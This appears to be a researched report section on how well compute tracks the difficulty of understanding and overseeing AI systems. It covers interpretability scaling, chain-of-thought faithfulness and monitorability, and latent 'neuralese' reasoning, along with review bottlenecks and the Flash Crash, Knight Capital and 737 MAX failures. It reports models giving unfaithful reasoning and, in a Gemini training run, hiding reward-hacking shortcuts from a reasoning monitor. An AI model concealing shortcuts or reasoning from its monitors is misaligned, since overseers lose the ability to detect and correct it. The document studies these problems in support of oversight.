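
The evidence for ordinary models is more scattered. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This suggests that larger models may use one mechanism where smaller ones use several, which would leave less to explain. However, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that methods developed on small models may not transfer to the largest ones, and that the computation needed for a full circuit analysis grows steeply with model size.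 In the simplest version, researchers alter one part of the model at a time and run it again. If a model has ten times as many parts and each run takes ten times the computation, testing every part takes a hundred times as much. Researchers can approximate the tests with less computation, but the results are less accurate.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train the network of features used to explain two of Google's open models. The estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 210 hours on one H100 chip, for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2 billion parameters, and 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3,844 hours, for Gemma 2 9B. The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, and its network of features takes 18 times as much compute to train. But Google also trained the larger model on four times as much text, 8 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. By the rule of six operations per parameter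 per token, training the network of features takes between 1 and 2 per cent as much compute as training the model itself in both cases.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger one may need a finer set of features for an equally good explanation. But if the ratio held, any company that could afford to train a model could afford the computing for this part of the work, which would also require human hours.

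### Models with mostly zero weights

OpenAI researchers have made the trade-off between computation and understanding explicit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, the parameters that connect one part of a network to another, and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't mix many unrelated signals, so this training favors models that represent concepts separately.

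The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention component later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

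Researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close the list incorrectly. When they tested long lists, the model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts a new failure, even in models it was not written for, is better than one that only fits existing observations.

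Gao and colleagues estimate that the models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of the same ability. Much of the extra computation is probably multiplication by zero, because ordinary chips and software can't efficiently skip zeros scattered through a grid of numbers.

A rule based on training compute would therefore treat the more readable model as the more dangerous one. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, well below the European threshold of 10²⁵. If the same multiples applied at that scale, a sparse model that was equally capable but easier to understand would take between 7 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is far above the European threshold and might also exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶.

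Nobody has built such a model. Gao and colleagues report that they could not keep their sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. But within the range they tested, enlarging a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to interpret.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in a sparse model can be explained individually. The zero weights need no explanation, so this accounts for a large share of all the model's weights, which is not true of ordinary models.

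### Will interpretability keep up?

Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. Research so far gives some support for this. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas an AI agent works through long tasks in changing surroundings. Gao and colleagues worry that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

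Supporters of automation reply that the field has mostly lacked labour. A day of work per circuit is a lot for a human researcher, but a company could run thousands of AI agents at once. Anthropic expects to need a better method, and perhaps help from AI, to interpret the long chains of reasoning that newer models produce. Gao and colleagues see their sparse circuits as a natural complement to automated methods.

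The disagreement depends largely on whether researchers lack time or lack the right units for describing a model. If good explanations exist and just take time to find, more agents will find more of them, and growth in computing power will help the researchers as well as the models. If nobody yet has the right units, more agents will just produce more unsatisfactory descriptions. Anthropic's failures with attention and with the scrambled request look more like the second problem. Gao and colleagues also suspect that the lack of better units is holding back automated interpretability.

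There is a further difficulty if a model might mislead the people who study it. Barez and colleagues compare six approaches to interpretability, and these four show the trade-off:

| Approach | Ability to scale | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the whole mechanism | Low | High |
| Solve a practical safety problem without a full explanation | High | Medium |
| Automate the analysis | Medium | Low |
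| Train the model to explain itself | High | Low |

The survey's ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The approach it rates most robust is also the one it rates least scalable, and the only one of the four that aims to rule out a hidden mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, there may still be one in the other 70 per cent.

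Among ordinary models built to the same design, larger ones are probably harder to explain in full because there is more to explain. Training compute may therefore be a reasonable rough guide to how hard a model in such a group is to understand. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving researchers the same number of hours with ordinary models of increasing size and measuring how well they could then predict each one's behaviour. The guide fails across different designs. The sparse models were easier to understand than ordinary ones of equal ability, even though they used far more computation, and the weather simulation is readable at any size.

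The rate of computation is an even poorer guide to how hard a system is to understand. Running 2,000 copies of a model takes 2,000 times as many FLOP/s as running one, but the copies all have the same parameters, so whatever researchers learn about the quotation-mark circuit in one holds for the rest. The extra computation does make explaining particular answers more work, since every copy writes different text and each diagram in Anthropic's method applies to one token in one prompt.

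## Can people keep up by reading what an AI writes?

People can catch a good deal of misbehaviour by reading an AI's answers and written reasoning, but they can't keep up with a fast system this way. The text leaves out some of what produced the answer, and AIs already write more than reviewers can read carefully. Reviewers still rely on the text because explaining a single token from a model's internal processing can take hours. OpenAI said in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning had helped it catch misaligned behaviour during training, according to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026).

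There is good reason to expect written reasoning to be informative, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next step, much as a person does in long division, so the text is part of the calculation. But if the model can solve the problem with the computation for a single token, it could write almost anything beforehand and still reach the same answer.

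*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two properties of written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow it, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model graded the reasoning of several leading models on difficult benchmarks, and they did well on both. But an explanation can be clear and complete without being true. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, explained that it had added two numbers by carrying the one, when it had used a different method.

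### Planting a hint

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if its steps correspond to the ones that actually produced the answer. They can't easily inspect the actual steps, so they often plant a hint and measure its effect. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a test of this kind, which works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
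2. They ask again with a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue suggested.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning describes the cue's influence.

DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, described the influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried a wider range of hints and found lower rates for reasoning models, with 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

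How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model's average rate on one test will hold in a new situation.

Reading a model's reasoning works better for discovering a habit than for stopping a single act. Suppose a model mentions a cue in 59 per cent of the answers it affects, independently each time. Someone who reads five affected answers has a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.41⁵) of seeing at least one mention. If the model mentions the cue in only 25 per cent of them, the chance is 76 per cent. But a clerk who must approve or refuse one payment has only one piece of reasoning to read. If the cue affected that answer, the clerk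 would have a 41 per cent chance of seeing no mention of it at the higher rate, and a 75 per cent chance at the lower. Reading more answers helps much less if a model consistently omits one kind of influence, as DeepSeek-R1 did with helpful hints.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model answers yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. Other researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the text.

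### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training a model on its written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests and does nothing else.

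Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model. By the end of the run, words about shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions had risen by 26 per cent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

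The 61 per cent fall is in a word count, so it greatly overstates the change in the model's openness. If the 26 per cent rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model left about 11 of these unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

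Google has fairly good evidence that the penalty was responsible. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, but Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI has also graded written reasoning by accident. It investigated whether this had made the affected models harder to monitor and judged a substantial effect unlikely. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

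This kind of penalty adds almost nothing to training compute. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could therefore differ greatly in how much a reader can learn from their reasoning.

### A small model that reasons for longer

The computation a model uses per token can make more difference to a reader than the total. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. The monitor in these tests is another language model. OpenAI built 13 evaluations around three questions:

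- If researchers change something in the prompt, can the monitor find out from the reasoning why the behaviour changed?
- If a problem has only a few possible solutions, can the monitor tell which one the model used?
- If researchers can measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated, can the monitor predict it?

The score rewards a monitor for catching misbehaviour without raising false alarms. In its simplest form,

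score = share of bad cases the monitor flags × share of good cases it clears

A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the bad cases and clears 80 per cent of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the good ones.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the model's written reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer. To find out how model size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, the computation used for the main training run. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models that did equally well on standard tests.

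A small model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly and performed about as well. The small model also used more inference compute, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". If a developer instead used that extra compute to make the large model reason for longer, the results would be slightly better, but the reasoning would be harder to monitor.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows what the computation is used for. It assumes an average reading speed and the usual estimate of two operations per active parameter per token.

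| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Total computation | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Computation per token | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| Time to read the text | 3 minutes | 63 minutes |

The small model does twice as much computation in total but only a tenth as much between one token and the next, so it can work out less without writing it down. A rule that limited inference compute would favour the large model, even though it is harder to monitor. Training compute is a better guide to ease of monitoring here, since the small model needed less of it.

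Text that is easier to monitor may still be too long for a person to read. A language model used as a monitor can easily process an hour of text, but a human supervisor would probably skim it or wait for a summary.

OpenAI acknowledges that it trained each model only once and that the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. It also acknowledges that the capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might change on less familiar tasks. Nor does its comparison account for how long users wait for the answer, another limit it acknowledges.

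People can also ask for more text afterwards. OpenAI tried follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint meaningfully. These helped, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly, but most of the useful information was in the new reasoning rather than in the reply to the user.

### Will reasoning stay readable as models grow?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is more pessimistic than the company's work from a year earlier, concluding that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It uses two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. A model that does well on the first can rely less on written reasoning, and one that does well on the second could leave things out of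 it. Lower perplexity and some design changes improved reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect.

In December 2025, OpenAI found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs did not make monitoring materially harder. This is compatible with a model being able to shape its reasoning, because it may not yet do so. Developers may also not notice the ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for such control did not yet exist.

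Pachocki proposes using perplexity as a measure for limiting AI. If models that predict text better also need to write less down, perplexity tracks one part of control risk, which is how much a model can do without a reader seeing it.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Developers could also let a model do more of its reasoning in lists of numbers, an approach researchers call latent reasoning or "neuralese". In an ordinary language model, each layer can use what the same or earlier layers computed for previous tokens, but the last layer's results can return to the first layer only as a written token. Long chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through words at regular intervals.

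Words can carry far less information than the numbers a model uses internally. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A list of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much. A model probably uses only part of that capacity, but the difference explains why developers are attracted to reasoning in numbers. When a model reasons this way, a reader can still see the answer but not the intermediate results, so they can't see whether the model considered cheating, misread the instructions or relied on a false assumption. To recover any of this, researchers would have to interpret the numbers, and they would face the same difficulties that Anthropic did in its tracing work.

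In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI was using a limited step in this direction, known as recurrent depth, in its Astra model. The model passes a token's numbers through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. If it repeats all of them,

FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters × number of passes

With four passes, the model does four times the computation per token using the same parameters, but a reader sees no extra text. The added computation lets a company get better results from a smaller, cheaper model.

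Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quoted his main concern, that OpenAI might scale up the technique until a model reasoned almost entirely without words. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but feared that OpenAI could now massively increase the number of passes.

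Pachocki replied that preserving readable reasoning was a core goal of OpenAI's research. He did not deny that Astra used the technique, but said that Astra's depth of computation, the longest chain of steps it can do before it has to write something, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little reasoning without writing it down, so by this argument Astra must still write down much of its own.

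Depth is more relevant here than FLOP/s because it limits how long a model can reason before producing a word. But a better-trained model can do more with the same depth, as OpenAI's finding about perplexity implies, and a model that has to write down some of its reasoning may still give an incomplete account of it.

OpenAI's tests of the finished model give more direct evidence. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to OpenAI's report on its safety tests (the system card), which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. This confirms a decline but doesn't show that recurrent depth caused it. The post predicts that within a year, monitoring a model's reasoning will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now relies on it for, and finds no promising backup plan.

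*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well people can monitor their models. The system card includes this information. Other developers can run many of the same tests because *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets for those tests. Outsiders still need access to a model's full reasoning, which only some companies provide.

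### When output doubles and reviewers don't

Even perfectly faithful text is useful only if somebody reads it. In October 2026 Infobae reported, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If reviewing a colleague's daily code took one hour in 2024, it would now take over 45 hours at the same speed.

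*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* provides the most detailed evidence on how reviewers cope. It follows 802 developers at a software company and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that it would use AI to double the number of merged pull requests, which are the changes accepted into its software.

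Early and heavy users of AI were already more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The study instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Because people started at different times, this helps separate the effect of AI from the effects of the announcement or the season.

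Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this rise to AI, an increase of about 1.46 times, and some stricter methods gave lower and less certain estimates. Whatever the cause, the load per reviewer roughly doubled, because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

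Most of the extra work did not get a careful human review. The share of pull requests on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The total number of pull requests tripled and the share with no human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so about nine times as many changes had no human review (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from 19 to about 84 per cent.

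Computing power would have been a poor guide to this load. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose about twentyfold per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. Spending measures computation imperfectly because prices change, but most of the extra AI use did not produce more changes for people to read.

Bodkin and colleagues found a milder pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI were reviewed by someone other than the author, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors that Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per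 cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Their rate was already low before the agents arrived, so AI explains only part of the difference.

### What an unchanged reversion rate can show

Despite all this, the software company did not reverse a larger share of its changes after accepting them. The rate of later fixes also stayed flat. One could conclude that review had kept up, or that much of the earlier review had been unnecessary. But a reversion requires someone to find the fault:

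reversion rate = share of changes with a serious fault × share of those faults that people find and reverse

If 5 per cent of changes are faulty and people reverse 40 per cent of those, the reversal rate is 2 per cent of all changes, and 3 per cent leave a fault in the software. If 10 per cent are faulty and people reverse 20 per cent of those, the reversal rate is still 2 per cent, but 8 per cent of changes leave a fault in the software.

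The flat rate is better evidence about obvious faults than about hidden ones. If a change crashes the product, customers complain whether or not anyone reviewed it, so a large increase in such faults would probably have appeared in the figures. The rate is weak evidence about security weaknesses and calculations that are wrong only in rare cases, because these may go unnoticed for months and AI didn't write most of the company's code until near the end of the period.

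Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general. This might be a sign of faults in the new code, or developers might have used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. The researchers had no records to show which, but they found that after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature. That counts somewhat against faults in the new code as the explanation. But even if AI's changes are as good as people's and reviewers find the same share of faults, a company that accepts three times as many changes also leaves about three times as many faults in its software.

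A company could test its reviewers directly by adding known, harmless faults to a sample of changes before review and removing them afterwards. If the reviewers found only 12 of 20 planted faults, they would probably miss a good share of similar real ones.

### From writing code to releasing it

Developers can write more code without releasing more software to the public. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when far fewer people used AI. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

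| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that AI output can replace human effort only to a small extent, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with a single stage, where code and human effort both start at 1 and count equally,

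output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent unless people also did more.

This bottleneck is partly good for human control. If people still decide what to release, a machine that writes 17 times as much code does not change the public's software 17 times as fast. But a company under pressure to ship more can release more by reviewing less, as the software company did. If lines and releases grew at the rates in the table, about 13 times as much code would be written for each release, though developers may have discarded or rewritten much of it.

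Some of the gap may close with time. Quartz (2026) points out that code can take weeks or months to reach a release and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The study also leaves out companies' internal software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the use of new apps in the first three months after release. Much of the extra software may therefore have had few users to notice its faults.

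## What besides computing power decides whether people can step in in time?

How long people have to step in, and whether they can use that time, depends mostly on what the system can affect, what its operators can see and what they can undo. A company can often repair faulty software weeks after releasing it, because many faults do their damage slowly. When a system fails on a stock exchange or an aircraft, people may have only minutes or seconds to respond. Some of the best-documented failures of automation involved programs that did very little computing.

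### Four indicators

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), two computer scientists propose four indicators of whether people could intervene in time if an AI system failed:

- Time delay is how long the system takes to have a significant effect. An order of magnitude, such as seconds or hours, is enough.
- Observability is how well people can see the system's relevant inner workings, from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for workings that are trivial to understand.
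- Human attention is how much of the day an operator spends monitoring the system when nothing seems wrong. If nobody monitors it regularly, it is the time between checks.
- Correctability is how easily an operator can deal with a failure, from 0 for impossible to 5 for trivial. It is high if people can switch the system off without disruption or bring in a backup quickly.

Computing power is not one of the four factors. A faster computer may shorten the time delay, but the delay also depends on what happens to the output. A program that computes for an hour and then places a trade within a millisecond leaves people at most a millisecond to stop it, unless the program shows them its decision earlier.

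The scheme draws on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system interact in ways that operators don't expect, and a failure in one part of a tightly coupled system quickly reaches the others. Nuclear power plants are both complex and tightly coupled, while railways are tightly coupled but fairly simple, and universities are complex but loosely coupled.

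Tight coupling is dangerous partly because the delay between one step and the next is short. On an assembly line, the delay is at least a few seconds, so a worker can see a problem and stop it from spreading. Automated trading can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before anyone realises something is wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend extra monitoring for any system that has a very short delay and is either hard to observe or given little attention, unless its effects are trivial. If people can neither correct a system easily nor take it offline, they recommend a backup that does not use AI.

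They give the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, a time delay of seconds, an observability of 3, attention at intervals of weeks and a correctability of 5. HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, gets milliseconds, 1, weeks and 0. Both can act long before anyone looks. The Roomba's owner can reset it or sweep the floor by hand, and Williams and Yampolskiy put the worst damage at about $200. HAL controls the crew's life support and is very difficult to switch off. (They add in a footnote that a similar robot tangled itself in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics. That was more harm than they had thought possible.)

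These scores are judgements and are not always consistent, so a one-point difference between two systems means little. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted hate speech on Twitter in 2016, gets only 2 for correctability, although Williams and Yampolskiy say that switching it off had no practical drawback.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, as a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) recalls in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010). At 2:32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time,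 according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

This rule made the program sell faster as the panic grew. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its sales target for the next minute was 900, and if 50,000 did, the target was 4,500. Much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose computers were passing the same contracts back and forth, so high volume was not the sign of plentiful buyers that it normally is. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the final report by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

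The fall spread from futures to shares as traders moved between markets. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points in minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to rise, although the program went on selling until 2:51.

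Hardly anyone in the market could tell what was causing the price moves that everyone could see. Many firms paused their own trading systems because they could not tell whether the prices were real. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but it left even fewer buyers. The two regulators took nearly five months to publish their final explanation, which was that one large automated sale had set off the collapse in a market already under stress, though Chilton stresses that there was "no one culprit".

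Once in the previous 12 months, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, by combining manual trading with programs that took price and time into account. So even without using a slower computer, it could have given itself and everyone else far more time to react.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 began. In the preceding days, a technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that made Power Peg stop once it had filled a customer's order, and had not retested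 the function. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Between 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so they missed the chance to fix the fault before it cost the company any money.

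When trading began, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept buying and selling long after it had filled them. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account combined several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

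While the technology team looked for the cause, the servers stayed connected to the market. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short $3.15 billion more. If those positions grew evenly and all passed through that account, they exceeded the limit within the first second.

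The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the servers with those coming in, no firm-wide limit that would stop trading automatically, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule that requires such controls. The order doesn't give the servers' computing power, but eight ordinary servers of that period would together have performed only a few trillion operations a second. The AI part of a recent iPhone's chip can perform up to 35 trillion, though probably with less precise numbers.

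### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. If a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. This took almost no computation, because MCAS mainly had to compare a reading with a threshold.

Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds after they stopped. They could also disconnect the motor that moved the tail, using two cutout switches. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, describes three flights on which a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS:

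| Flight | Sensor disagreement | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Noticed the automatic movements, used the cutout switches and adjusted the tail by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements with the wheel switches, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Apparently used the cutout switches, then reconnected the motor | Crashed, killing 157 |

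The two Lion Air crews flew the same aircraft with the same software and the same fault. The second crew had time to counter MCAS repeatedly for about six minutes, and the cutout switches were within reach. They seem to have lacked a clear indication of which problem to deal with first. The faulty reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes.

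The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches soon after the second automatic movement, so they appear to have understood at least part of the problem. Correcting it would have been easy at the start, but it had become difficult by the time they disconnected the motor. The tail was still in the wrong position, and they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact they seem to have reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

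Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, within about four seconds according to a congressional report cited by CBS News. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests for its safety assessment reproduced the movement of the tail but not the warnings that a faulty sensor would also cause. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and recommended cockpit systems that show which action matters most. The NTSB based these findings on preliminary accident reports and did not assess the pilots' actions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) also blamed a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the aviation regulator.

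### Rating the failures

Williams and Yampolskiy did not rate these three systems. The last four rows below apply their scales to the failures and to a weather forecast.

| System | Time delay | Observability | Human attention | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba | Seconds | 3 | Every few weeks | 5 |
| HAL 9000 | Milliseconds | 1 | Every few weeks | 0 |
| Flash Crash selling program | Seconds | 2 | All day | 3 |
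| Knight's order servers | Milliseconds | 1 | All day | 2 |
| 737 MAX flight software | Seconds | 2 | Whole flight | 2 |
| Weather forecast | Hours | 4 | Several times a day | 5 |

The correctability scores for the failures are the most debatable. Disconnecting Knight's servers would have been simple but would not have undone the trades. The cutout switches worked well early in a flight and poorly later. During the Flash Crash, the exchange could pause trading, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

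The weather forecast uses far more computing power than any of these programs needed. After an upgrade in 2023, each of the two supercomputers behind US national forecasts could perform up to about 14.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, thousands of times the estimate for Knight's servers. Yet a forecaster can compare the forecast with observations and other forecasts, and reject it before issuing a warning. If an energy company used the same forecast in a program that bought electricity automatically, the delay between forecast and action would fall from hours to seconds, while the amount of computation would stay almost the same.

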